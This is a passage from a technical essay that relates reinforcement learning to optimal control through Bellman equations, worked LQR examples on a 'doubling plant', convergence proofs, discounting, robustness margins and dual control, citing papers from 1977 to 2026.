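Ian Witten's case shows how separate the strands were. In 1977 Witten published what Sutton and Barto believe to be the first temporal-difference learning rule, as part of an adaptive controller for the kind of problem Bellman had defined. His work joined trial and error to optimal control, but Sutton and Barto, the two people working hardest on the subject, didn't know about it for years. Barto and colleagues afterwards drew a mathematically exact connection between the strands. They showed that the critic's learning rule follows from the dynamic programming equation when the learner uses the reward and state it actually met in place of averages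 it can't calculate.

One of Wiener's ideas looks more like modern reinforcement learning. To explain how pain could teach a steer to avoid a fence, he supposed that the nervous system might send out a general message addressed "To-whom-it-may-concern". It would go everywhere, perhaps through the blood, and would alter only the pathways that had been active at about that time. He said plainly that the evidence supported this only as a conjecture. In the 1990s several groups of neuroscientists and modellers noticed that brain cells that release the chemical dopamine behave much like a temporal-difference error, and a widely broadcast signal that changes recently active connections is now a familiar idea in neuroscience. Sutton and Barto credit those groups with the discovery, and their account of the early history of reinforcement learning mentions neither Wiener nor Ashby.

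An omission like that doesn't prove there was no influence, and at least one person links the two groups. Oliver Selfridge had been Wiener's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1985 he, Sutton and Barto published a paper on training robots. Sutton and Barto thanked him in 1991 for discussions, and again in their textbook for "emphasizing the breadth and importance of adaptation". Selfridge could well have brought that emphasis from Wiener, but it is very different from the idea of maximising a reward, which Sutton and Barto say they got from Klopf.

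Influence in the other direction is easier to find. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener described the role of feedback in engineering and biology as "well established" and urged colleagues to move on to new fields. One of the chapters he added was about machines that learn, and in it he discussed Arthur Samuel's draughts program, an early reinforcement learner that he had read about. It was the first program to use a temporal-difference method, and Sutton and Barto write that its inspiration apparently came from Shannon's paper on chess.

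## Mathematics: where control and reinforcement learning coincide

Optimal control and reinforcement learning solve the same equation when they state a problem in the same way. The equation comes from Bellman's dynamic programming and rests on the principle of optimality, which Bertsekas (2019) explains with a car journey in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*. If the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston goes through Chicago, the part after Chicago must be the fastest route from there to Boston. Otherwise the driver could change roads in Chicago and arrive sooner.

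### One equation in two notations

Control engineers usually minimise a cost. In their notation the **Bellman equation** is:

> J(x) = minimum over u of [ c(x, u) + J(x′) ]

Reinforcement learning researchers usually maximise a reward, and write:

> V(s) = maximum over a of [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

| Control | Reinforcement learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x | s | The state now |
| u | a | The action |
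| c(x, u) | r(s, a) | The cost or reward of this one step |
| x′ | s′ | The state that the action leads to |
| J | V | The total future cost or reward from a state, if every later action is the best one |

In words, the lowest total cost from the current state is the smallest possible sum of this step's cost and the lowest total cost from the next state. If chance affects the next state, the last term becomes an average over the possible next states. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) also multiplies that term by a discount factor.

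Changing the sign turns one equation into the other. If each reward is the negative of the cost, so that r = −c and V = −J, then choosing the smaller of two costs, 3 and 5, is the same as choosing the larger of two rewards, −3 and −5. Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. It maximises rewards in its first half, then switches to minimising costs, with a one-sentence warning to the reader.

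"In the same way" requires that both sides have the same states, actions and plant, that they add up future costs or rewards in the same manner, and that the controller sees the whole state. Under these conditions, the equation covers much more than regulation. Bertsekas applies it to a problem with no set point, in which a machine must perform four operations, A to D. B has to come after A, D has to come after C, and each changeover has a cost. The state is the set of operations already done. If the machine starts with A, the cheapest next operation is B, at a cost of 2, but the total then comes to 11. Doing C next costs 3, but the total comes to only 8.

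### A plant worked by hand

Take a made-up plant whose state is a single number, x. Left alone, it doubles at every step, so a deviation of 1 becomes 1,024 after ten steps. The controller can add any number u:

> next state = 2x + u
> cost per step = x² + u²

The x² term is the squared distance from a set point of zero, and the u² term penalizes effort. Because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, this is a **linear quadratic regulator** (LQR) problem, the standard test case in optimal control. Costs are not discounted, so they count equally no matter when they occur.

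The total future cost in such a problem always has the form J(x) = px², so solving the Bellman equation means finding the one number p. Substituting px² for J gives:

> px² = minimum over u of [ x² + u² + p(2x + u)² ]

The bracket is smallest where its slope with respect to u is zero, which means 2u + 2p(2x + u) = 0, or u = −[2p/(1 + p)]x. Putting this action back into the bracket gives a rule for improving a guess at p:

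> new p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p)

Starting from p = 0, which is correct if no steps remain, the rule gives 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and 4.231, approaching 4.236 (exactly 2 + √5). Each number is the right coefficient for a task one step longer than the last. The numbers settle because a good controller soon brings the state so close to zero that further steps add almost nothing to the total. The final p satisfies what control engineers call a Riccati equation. Reinforcement learning researchers call the repeated calculation value iteration.

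With p = 4.236, the action is u = −1.618x. The next state is 2x − 1.618x = 0.382x, so a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.382, then 0.146, then 0.056, at a total cost of 4.236. A gain of 2 would remove the deviation in a single step, but the total cost would be 5.

Only the signs change in reward notation. The reward is −x² − u², the value function is −4.236x², and the best policy is still to push back with 1.618 times the deviation. A reinforcement learner that solved this problem exactly would learn ordinary negative feedback, even though nobody had told it that zero was the target.

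### One Q-learning update on the same plant

Now suppose the learner doesn't know the rule 2x + u. It keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each state and action, and revises it by the Q-learning rule that Watkins introduced. Suppose its current estimates happen to be the ones that follow from p = 3:

> Q(x, u) = −[ x² + u² + 3(2x + u)² ]

The plant is in state 1 and the learner tries the action −1.

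1. The current estimate for this pair is −(1 + 1 + 3) = −5.
2. The learner acts. It receives a reward of −2, and the next state is 2 − 1 = 1.
3. By its own estimates, the best action in state 1 is −1.5, which is worth −4.
4. The target is the reward plus that value, −2 − 4 = −6.
5. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the estimate, −6 − (−5) = −1.

With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves from −5 to −5.1, slightly closer to the true value of −6.236.

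This resembles feedback control because the learner compares an estimate with a target and removes a fraction of the difference. Sutton and colleagues call the step sizes a "gain sequence". But half of the target is the learner's own estimate of state 1's value, so the target moves when that estimate changes, whereas a thermostat's set point doesn't depend on anything the thermostat has learned.

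The bigger difference, as with the can-collecting robot's dead battery, is that the temporal-difference error corrects a prediction and doesn't show which way to change the action. Suppose the learner already has perfect estimates and tries −1 in state 1 again. The estimate is −6.236, the target is −2 − 4.236 = −6.236, and the temporal-difference error is zero. Yet the plant is still one unit away from zero, and the action cost 2 more than the best one would have.

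The learner finds which way to change the action by comparing Q for different actions or by using the slope of Q. *Parallel Policy-Gradient Methods for Parameter Optimization of Nonlinear Feedback Controllers* (2026) writes this slope in control notation as the extra effort cost of a slightly larger action plus its effect on future cost. In the example, with p = 3, these two parts are −2 and +6, so raising u would raise the cost, and the controller should push harder in the negative direction. When the paper uses this slope to improve a whole control law, the formula has the same form as the deterministic policy gradient theorem in reinforcement learning.

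### Proofs that the learner gets there

Sharing an equation with optimal control would be worth little if learners never found its solution. Watkins and Dayan set out the exact conditions for Watkins's convergence result. Q-learning's estimates reach the true values with probability 1 if:

- there are finitely many states and actions, with a separate table entry for each pair;
- the rewards are bounded;
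- the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

They also sketched an extension to problems without discounting, if the process is certain to reach a final state eventually.

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each step of the learner's experience (the state, action, reward and next state) is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order. To take an action in the game, the player searches down from the top for a card that matches the current state and action, then tosses a coin weighted by the step size. If it lands heads, the player receives the reward and moves to the next state recorded on the card. Otherwise, the player keeps searching further down. The proof shows that the learner's current estimates are exactly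 the optimal values for this game, and that the game becomes increasingly like the real environment as the deck grows.

Convergence proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists published proofs with serious gaps, including one in a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum withdrew a major result. Zhang therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that Q-learning converges for finite, discounted problems.

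The doubling plant is outside this theorem, because its state can be any number and its costs have no upper limit. This matters because the equation for p has another solution, −0.236. It satisfies the Bellman equation but can't be a cost, because a sum of squares can't be negative. The resulting control law, u = +0.618x, pushes the state away from zero, multiplying it by 2.618 at every step. The hand calculation avoided this solution by starting from zero.

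Bradtke, in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, found the same problem in a similar plant, with next state x + u and a discount factor of 0.9. In experiments, a version of Watkins's rule settled on whichever solution was near its first estimates. Bradtke instead learned the value of one fixed control law at a time, improved the law, and repeated. On a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables, eight improvements of 500 time steps each brought the controller about as close to the optimum as the computer's arithmetic allowed. Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto (1994), in *Adaptive linear quadratic control using policy iteration*, presented a proof that this method converges and described it as the first such result for a continuous problem. Bradtke's statement of the theorem requires a controllable plant, an initial control law that already stabilises it, and enough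 variation in the actions.

**Policy gradient** methods skip the value estimates and adjust the control law directly, in small steps down the slope of the total cost. If the doubling plant starts in state 1 with a gain of 2, the total cost is 5. The slope there is 4, so a step size of 0.05 lowers the gain to 1.8 and the cost to 4.42. The next step lowers the gain to 1.70 and the cost to 4.28, and the gain keeps falling towards 1.618.

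*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2019) proves that a method that only moves downhill in cost reaches the optimal controller. Such a method could get stuck on some problems, and the paper shows that this one is not convex: with three or more state variables, two control laws with finite cost can have an average with infinite cost. The method still succeeds because the gap between the current cost and the best cost is never more than a constant times the square of the slope, so the slope is zero only when the controller is already optimal.

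The proof has two conditions that are easy to see on the doubling plant. The starting gain has to stabilise it, which here means a gain between 1 and 3. With a gain of 0.5 the state grows by half at every step, the total cost is infinite, and there is no slope to follow. The starting states also have to vary enough to test the controller. If every trial began at exactly zero, every gain would cost nothing and all of them would look equally good. (With several state variables, the starting states must cover every direction.)

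Fazel and colleagues also analyzed a learner that has no model of the plant. It adds small random changes to the gain, runs the plant with each changed gain, and estimates the slope of the cost from the results. With enough trials, the learner gets as close to the optimum as desired, with high probability. But the analysis assumes that nothing disturbs the plant after a trial begins, which is never true of a real plant.

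Song and Iannelli (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data*, added random disturbances of unlimited size at every step. Starting from a stabilising gain, the learner still comes within a chosen distance of the best cost with a stated probability, though it needs more trials. It doesn't reach the optimum exactly, because any finite number of trials leaves some error in the estimated slope. In a simulation of a Boeing 747, they added artificial errors to the slope. Small errors left the controller somewhat short of the optimum, and larger ones made the learning diverge until they reduced the step size.

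In these guarantees, the safe step sizes and numbers of trials depend on properties of the plant that a learner without a model doesn't know. The theorems prove that suitable settings exist, but an engineer still has to find them by some other means.

### Why "direct adaptive optimal control"

Sutton and colleagues called reinforcement learning "direct adaptive optimal control". "Optimal" means that it minimises a total cost, "adaptive" that it starts without a good model of the plant, and "direct" that it never estimates a model. Indirect methods, which do estimate one, can reach the same controller, as the doubling plant shows.

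An *indirect* method first estimates a model of the plant. Suppose the engineer knows that the next state is ax + bu, but not the values of a and b. In state 1, doing nothing leads to 2, so a = 2. An action of −1 from the same state leads to 1, so b = 1. The engineer then solves the Bellman equation for this model and gets the gain of 1.618. Acting as though the estimated model were exact is called certainty equivalence. Noisy measurements require many more than two observations, but the procedure is the same.

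A direct learner could instead fit the Q function, which for this plant has three coefficients. Once learned, it is:

> Q(x, u) = −[ 17.944x² + 16.944xu + 5.236u² ]

The best action is −16.944/(2 × 5.236) times x, which is again −1.618x. The learner has found the right gain without estimating a or b. Reinforcement learning researchers would call this method "model-free", but Recht points out that the phrase almost always means only that there is no model of how states change. The method still relies on the strong assumption that three coefficients are enough.

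Both kinds of method have to experiment. If the controller always applies u = −1.618x, all anyone can observe is that the state shrinks to 0.382 of its value at each step. The same thing would happen with a plant where a = 2 and b = 1, one where a = 3.618 and b = 2, or one where a = 0.382 and b = 0, so that the controller has no effect. Control engineers deal with this by adding a probing signal to the action, while reinforcement learners explore. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by treating the probing as the randomness of a policy, so the cost function it minimises includes the cost of probing.

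The direct and indirect labels are still in use. *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts existing data-driven methods into these two classes. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) compares one policy gradient method of each kind and finds that the indirect method can reuse all its old data, while the direct method needs fresh trials at every update.

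The two approaches overlap. Watkins and Dayan noted that a Q-learner can store its experiences and learn from them again. If it replays them indefinitely, it converges on the best actions for the sample it has seen, which is the result certainty equivalence would have given. Sutton's 1990 design, Dyna, learns a model and a Q function together and trains the Q function on both real steps and steps simulated by the model.

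Sutton and colleagues also argued that the case for direct methods, which skip the model, is strongest in nonlinear optimal control, where computing a controller from a model takes a lot of computation. In linear regulation it takes little, so whether a method is direct makes little practical difference. The doubling plant therefore illustrates that the two approaches agree, but gives little reason to prefer the direct one.

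Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) observe in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* that a self-tuning regulator, a classical kind of adaptive controller, at first glance has the same objective as a modern reinforcement learner. Each starts with a provisional model or policy, then collects data to refine it. They add that the two research communities had little contact until recently.

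A derivation can show that two methods have the same form under stated assumptions, but it is not evidence that they have a common origin. Recht's example is random search, which makes small random changes to a controller and keeps those that help. Leonard Rastrigin, probably the first to propose it, was thinking of balancing an inverted pendulum, and by Recht's count four communities invented it independently. Two systems that share an equation can also behave differently while one of them is still learning. On the doubling plant, a designed regulator with a gain of 1.618 reduces a deviation of 1 to about 0.06 in three steps. If a learner working on the same equation has so far reached a gain of only 0.9, its deviation grows by 10% at every step.

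## Mathematics: where they differ

Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers reach the same solution only if they start with the same objective, discount factor, measurements and model. Different choices can change the result a great deal, even for the simple doubling plant, where state x and control input u give a next state of 2x + u and a cost of x² + u² per step.

### Targets and totals

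A regulator's objective has a peak. If x is the controlled quantity and r is the set point, the usual reward is:

> reward = −(x − r)²

With a set point of 65, the reward peaks when the room is at 65 degrees and falls to −1 at 64 or 66 and to −100 at 75, whereas the can-collecting robot's reward has no peak.

A designer can always write a set point as a reward, but writing a reward as a set point is harder. Suppose the office never holds more than 50 cans and the designer gives the robot a set point of 50 instead of a reward for each can. More cans still mean a smaller error, but the two objectives differ when outcomes are uncertain. If the robot counts cans, a certain 25 is worth the same as an even chance of 0 or 50. If it minimizes squared error, the certain 25 is better, because its squared error is 625 and the gamble's averages 1,250.

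The designer also has to know the set point. Sutton and colleagues pointed out that finding the path to follow is often the most important part of a control problem. Engineers who run industrial processes typically want to maximise yield or minimise energy use, which Sutton and colleagues argued can't generally be done by planning a path first and then tracking it. They conceded that tracking had proved easier to analyse and compute, and gave more reliable controllers in many applications.

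*A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) notes that without a set point, even the state where a system settles can depend on the discount factor. In a made-up fish farm, k tonnes left in the pond grow to 20√k tonnes by the next season, and the farmer wants the largest discounted total catch. With a discount factor very close to 1, the farmer should leave about 100 tonnes, which grow to 200 and allow a catch of 100 every season. With a discount factor of 0.5, the farmer should leave only 25 tonnes and catch 75, although nobody chose 25 tonnes as a target. On the doubling plant, zero is the best state at any discount factor, because staying there incurs no penalty.

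### Does a bounded target make an agent safe?

An agent with a target it can reach is safer in one respect than an agent that collects as much as it can. A robot with a target of 50 cans gains nothing from a fifty-first, so it has no reason to search the neighbours' offices for more. But it may still gain from making more certain that it has 50.

Suppose the reward is 1 if the bin holds at least 50 cans and 0 otherwise. The robot has counted 50, but there is an 8% chance that it miscounted, so its expected reward is 0.92. If each recount (with any correction needed) halves the remaining chance of failure, the expected reward rises to 0.96, then 0.98, then 0.99. The gains shrink but never reach zero. A program that maximises expected reward will therefore recount forever if there is no penalty for recounting. It will also buy better cameras and put a guard on the bin if these raise the probability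 at all, so capping the reward at 1 doesn't limit the resources it uses.

The designer could penalize effort. With a penalty of 0.001 per recount, the robot stops after six recounts, and with a penalty of one millionth it stops after sixteen. But a penalty limits only the resources it covers, so a robot penalized for recounts but not for electricity may use any amount of electricity. The designer could instead let the robot stop once it is 95% sure, which takes one recount. This makes a modest plan good enough, but it doesn't rule out an extravagant plan that also meets the 95% threshold.

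A thermostat doesn't have this problem. When the reading is slightly above 65°F, the furnace turns off, and no part of the thermostat estimates the chance that the reading is wrong. The undiscounted regulator on the doubling plant also pushes only in proportion to the deviation it measures. Starting from a deviation of 1, its total penalty for effort is about 3.1, however long it runs. So the objection holds against an agent that maximises expected reward and can use resources without penalty, but not against a controller whose control law only responds to a measured error.

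### Optimal and unstable

Discounting is often necessary in practice. If random disturbances never stop pushing a plant away from its set point, the undiscounted cost can be infinite under every policy, so cost cannot be used to rank the policies. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) justifies discounting on the grounds that it ensures policies with finite costs exist for a large class of such systems. But a policy can have a finite discounted cost even if the state grows without limit.

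With a discount factor γ, the best gain on the doubling plant comes from:

> p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp)
> gain = 2γp/(1 + γp)

With γ = 0.2, p is 2.236 and the gain is 0.618. The next state is 2x − 0.618x = 1.382x, so the deviation grows by 38% at every step even under the optimal policy. The optimal policy stabilises the plant only when the discount factor γ is above one third.

| Discount factor | Optimal gain | A deviation of 1 after one step | After ten steps |
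|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.618 | 1.382 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.281 | 0.719 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.578 | 0.422 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.382 | 0.00007 |

The optimisation is correct. At a discount factor of 0.2, each step's cost is 1.91 times the previous step's but is weighted only a fifth as much, so the discounted costs shrink and add up to 2.24. The stabilising gain of 1.618 would give a total discounted cost of 3.73, because it uses effort now to prevent later deviations that hardly count.

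de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, explain what goes wrong. The optimal law is certain to stabilise only an imaginary plant whose state also shrinks by a factor of √γ at every step. You, Molu and Abraham (2025), in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, derive a similar result for plants that change continuously, and interpret discounting as equivalent to controlling a more stable system. At a discount factor of 0.2, the imaginary plant takes a deviation of 1 to 0.894 without any help. The calculation therefore produces a good controller for a plant that hardly needs one.

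Few engineers would choose a discount factor as low as 0.2, and in problems like this one a discount factor close enough to 1 always guarantees stability, but how close depends on the plant. If an uncorrected deviation grows by only 1% per step and the cost is x² + 10,000u², which penalizes effort heavily, the threshold is 0.98. With a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal policy then lets the deviation keep growing. Slow problems are the main concern because most of the harm comes late.

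A higher discount factor doesn't always help stability, either. de Brusse and colleagues give an example with two state variables in which the optimal controller is stable at discount factors below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12. They also construct controllers that give up a little optimality to gain stability. For example, on the doubling plant at a discount factor of 0.2, a gain of 1.1 shrinks the deviation by 10% a step, at a discounted cost of 2.64, which is 18% above the optimum.

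Learning adds another way to get an unstable controller. The doubling plant's undiscounted Bellman equation has two solutions, only one of which stabilises it. You et al. prove that for linear plants the number of solutions grows very fast with the number of state variables. With ten variables there are normally at least 184,756, and exactly one gives a stable controller. Every solution makes the temporal-difference error zero everywhere, so a learner that only tries to remove this error can't distinguish between them. You et al. also show value-based methods settling on unstable solutions, and propose a neural network that can represent only positive costs, which would exclude the doubling plant's false solution of −0.236.

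### Safety margins

Engineers also want a controller to keep working when the plant isn't quite what they thought. Suppose the actuator on the doubling plant (the part that applies the push) has m times its nominal strength. With the undiscounted gain of 1.618, the next state is (2 − 1.618m)x, so the controller keeps the plant stable if m is between about 0.62 and 1.85, which includes an actuator that is a third too weak or four fifths too strong.

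This margin is narrow for LQR because the doubling plant changes so much between actions. If the controller acts ten times as often, with a next state of 1.1x + 0.1u, the range widens to between 0.44 and 9.3. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* give a general guarantee that an LQR controller acting continuously stays stable if the actuator has at least half its nominal strength, or if the response lags by up to a sixth of a cycle.

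The guarantee assumes that the controller measures every state variable exactly. Usually it has only a few noisy measurements, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which combines the measurements with a model of the plant to estimate the state. The LQR law then acts on the estimates. This combination is optimal for suitable noise, and engineers call it LQG control (the G is for Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution of the noise). Whether LQG controllers also had guaranteed margins was an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed with a counterexample that they do not.

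Doyle's plant has two state variables, and the controller gets a noisy measurement of only one. The designer chooses a weight for deviations and assumes a level of random disturbance. If both values are 1, the LQG controller tolerates an actuator between 0.92 and 1.06 times its nominal strength. With exact measurements of both variables, a controller designed with the same weight tolerates any strength above 0.47 times nominal. If both values are 1,000, an actuator a tenth of a percent too strong makes the LQG controller unstable, and large enough values make the margin arbitrarily small. The filter predicts the effect of each action from the actuator's nominal strength, so a wrong strength corrupts the estimates the controller acts on.

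The counterexample shows that a controller's optimality is no evidence that it has a margin, though it doesn't show that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle concluded that designers have to test each design. As a possible remedy, he suggested designing the filter as if there were additional noise, which makes the estimates somewhat less accurate.

A plant with several connected loops can also look safer than it is. *Structured Uncertainties* (2026), from Recht's notes on a graduate course about feedback and learning, gives a numerical example with two channels. If the modelling error is the same in both channels, the system tolerates an error of size 2. If the error can also leak from one channel into the other, the system tolerates an error of only 0.004. An engineer who tested the loops together, but only with equal errors, would overestimate the safe range by a factor of 500.

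### Acting in order to learn

A reinforcement learner has to explore because the reward for one action doesn't show what another action would have earned. Control theorists also found that they needed exploration when they stopped assuming that they knew the plant, so the need isn't unique to learning from reward.

Suppose nobody knows which way the doubling plant's actuator pushes. The next state is 2x + bu, where b is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A certainty-equivalent controller replaces b with its average, zero. Under that estimate no action has any effect, so the controller does nothing. The resulting states contain no information about the sign of b, so the estimate stays at zero and the state keeps doubling.

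A better controller tries a small push. From state 1, an action of 0.1 leads to either 2.1 or 1.9, which reveals the sign, and the controller can use the right gain from then on. The expected total cost is about 18, compared with 4.2 if the sign had been known from the start. Only about 0.05 of the difference comes from the push itself. Most of it comes from the deviation roughly doubling during the test step. If the measurements were noisy, a larger push would reveal the sign more clearly but disturb the plant more.

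The Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum named this problem **dual control** in a series of papers beginning in 1960. A dual controller has to regulate the plant and experiment on it with the same actions. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates Feldbaum's division of effort with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that an ordinary adaptive controller uses what it has observed so far, whereas a dual controller also considers how its current actions will affect what it can observe later.

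Exact solutions are rarely practical. Feldbaum wrote in 1963 that the most important problem for the immediate future was to develop approximate ones, and researchers in both fields have been doing so since. Sutton and colleagues suggested one of the crudest for Q-learning: take the action that looks best, but occasionally pick one at random, less often as time goes on. This learner explores without working out whether the information is worth gathering. Control engineers also use a supervisor that switches between several candidate controllers. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that switching can cause instability even when each of the systems it switches between is stable.

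So a controller needs to explore only when the effects of its actions are unknown, which is true of many controllers that engineers designed. The practical difference is where the experiments happen. A game-playing program can lose a million games without much harm, but experiments on a chemical plant can cause accidents.

### Where the reward goes after training

Once the doubling plant's undiscounted problem is solved, the controller needs only the number 1.618 to run, not the cost function or the value 4.236 used to calculate it. Likewise, a policy trained with reinforcement learning and then frozen can run its action loop without a reward.

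The gain also doesn't determine the objective. A gain of 1.618 is optimal if future costs count in full and effort has a weight of 1, but it is also optimal with a discount factor of 0.5 and an effort weight of about 0.19. The second objective discounts future costs heavily, yet both produce identical behaviour on this plant. Researchers try to infer objectives from behaviour, which they call inverse optimal control. In *Maximum Principles* (2026), Recht considers the problem too ill-posed to give insight into natural systems.

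A thermostat constantly compares the temperature with its set point, so turning the dial from 65°F to 60°F changes its behaviour at once. By contrast, if the owner of the doubling plant decides after training that the state should be 5 instead of 0, and rewrites the reward accordingly, the frozen policy still pushes the state to 0. To make the policy follow a dial, the designer would have had to include the dial among its inputs and vary it during training.

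Without reward, the policy also cannot correct a mistake made in training. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Recht describes the usual method in robotics, which is to optimise a policy in a simulator and then put it on a real robot. If the actuator has its nominal strength in the simulator but only 0.6 of that on the robot, the gain of 1.618 lets the deviation grow by about 3% a step. The reward would reflect the growing losses, but no learning algorithm is running by then to receive it. Robot designers try to prevent this by randomly varying the simulator's settings during training, so that the policy works across a range of plants. Recht compares this to dual control, and notes that someone still has to decide which settings are plausible.

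Some controllers use their objective while they run. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly simulates possible sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the sequence that best meets the objective, and then plans again. Changing the objective changes the controller's behaviour at the next step. A trained policy could in principle also use something like an objective while it runs, such as a prediction of what would have earned reward in training. The mathematics allows this but does not require it, so experiments are needed to find out whether language models do it.

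### The price of doing without a model

Direct methods can need far more data than indirect ones. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compares the two on LQR problems simple enough to allow exact answers. In these problems, the plant is stable, control effort carries no penalty, and the best action cancels the current state's effect on the next state, leaving only random noise.

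The model-based method is certainty equivalence, using a linear model fitted to the results of random actions. The model-free method, a policy gradient, adds random noise to the policy's actions, measures the costs that follow, and adjusts the policy towards the noise that was followed by lower costs. Luck also affects these costs, so researchers subtract from them a **baseline**, an estimate of what the cost would have been anyway.

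Let n be the number of state variables, d the number of control inputs, T the number of steps in a trial and N the number of trials. Tu and Recht measure how much worse each method's controller is than the best controller after many trials. The last column below ignores constant factors and uses n = 10, d = 5 and T = 100.

| Method | Excess cost grows as | Relative to the model-based method |
|---|---|---|
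| Model-based | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, in effect no baseline | T²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |
| Policy gradient, value function as baseline | Tdn²/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, advantage function as baseline | d²n/N | 5 |

The result for the model-based method is an upper bound and the others are lower bounds, so the gaps could be wider. Because the excess cost is inversely proportional to N, a ratio of 1,000 means roughly 1,000 times as many trials are needed for the same quality. Tu and Recht assumed that the learner was given the exact value function or advantage function (the difference between the value of an action and the value of the state), which in practice it would have to estimate from more data. They also proved that no method in a broad class, with or without a model, can improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor on these problems.

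The gap makes sense because the model-based method uses more of the information from each step. It learns from all n numbers that describe the new state, while the policy gradient method reduces the same experience to costs. Without a good baseline, the cost of one action is also mixed up with the noise of every later step.

The model-based method has an important advantage in these numbers because the plant really is linear, so the model has the right form and needs only the right coefficients. Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods learn more slowly but end up performing better, since they avoid the errors of a wrong model. Their theorem confirms that model-free methods learn more slowly on this family of problems, but it can't test whether they perform better when the model is wrong. Nobody has a short list of coefficients to estimate for a plant such as a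 codebase or a website.

### More than a cost to minimise

Recht's lectures use several of these difficulties to argue against treating control as only the minimisation of a cost. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht grants that optimal control is attractive because a designer can state what the controller should do and leave a computer to find the parameters. In the older approach, the designer fixes the form of the controller and tunes it by hand. The usual form is PID, in which the controller responds to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. With optimal control, the designer still has to tune, but now adjusts the cost until the solution behaves well. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping.

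*At least it's an ethos?* (2026) argues that exact solutions are usually out of reach once a problem has more than a few stages. Uncertain measurements make the problem harder still, and can even make it undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. A program that supposedly minimises a cost is therefore doing something else, and its designer may not know what. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the main exception, and Doyle's counterexample shows how quickly its guarantees disappear. Recht writes that if the goal is just to minimise cost, "we get cheap, fragile garbage out," and attributes robustness in practice to years of simulation, pilot programmes and engineering judgement.

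I̶t would be possible to accept all of this and still use reinforcement learning, provided that stability doesn't depend on the reward. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, design policies that are stable whatever the learning algorithm does to them. They start with an ordinary controller that already stabilises the plant, and add three steps:

1. A model of the plant predicts the next measurement, taking into account the action just applied.
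2. The policy subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement. The difference is the "surprise".
3. A neural network receives the surprise and adds a correction to the ordinary controller's action.

On the doubling plant, the ordinary controller could be the gain of 1.618. If the model is exact, only outside disturbances cause a surprise, because the prediction already includes the network's corrections. The network therefore can't amplify its own output around the loop. It is built so that, for every setting of its weights, its response to a passing disturbance dies away, and so the plant's does too. Training can then use any reward, including what Barbara and colleagues call "economic" rewards, which do nothing to encourage stability.

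The guarantee depends on a stabilising controller and an accurate model, both of which someone has to supply. If the model is wrong, the network's corrections cause surprises and the loop closes again. Barbara and colleagues want a strong form of stability, in which two copies of the system that start in different states and receive the same inputs end up behaving alike. They show that this can fail when a nonlinear plant has both incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances. A weaker property still holds in that case, and it keeps the effect of the disturbances bounded.

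*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) changes the reward instead. It starts with a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that some available action can always reduce by a fixed fraction. The reward penalises both this distance and any failure to reduce it fast enough. The paper proves that the optimal policy then returns the state to the target at an exponential rate, even though future rewards are discounted.

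The doubling plant shows how this works. With a discount factor of 0.2, the optimal gain was 0.618 and the deviation kept growing. If x² measures distance and the cost also includes any amount by which the next x² exceeds 90% of the present one, the optimal gain at the same discount factor rises to 1.05 and the deviation shrinks by about 5% a step. The added term penalizes growth in the current step, where discounting does not reduce the penalty.

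Olkin and colleagues used rewards of this kind to train a humanoid robot to walk with a stable gait. They used a bounded version, which is highest when the robot is exactly on its reference path. Their theorem applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find, so the evidence for the robot's stability is that it walked.

Both replies support Recht's argument more than they refute it. In each case the stability comes from something an engineer knew about the plant, either a working controller and a model or a suitable measure of distance, and not from optimisation alone. But the replies also show that this knowledge can be built into a learned policy, a possibility that Recht leaves little room for when he offers a choice between fragile optimisation and years of testing. Stability only means that the system settles, however. A stable controller on the fish farm could bring the stock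 smoothly down to 25 tonnes and hold it there.

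## Formal models of AI agents as regulators

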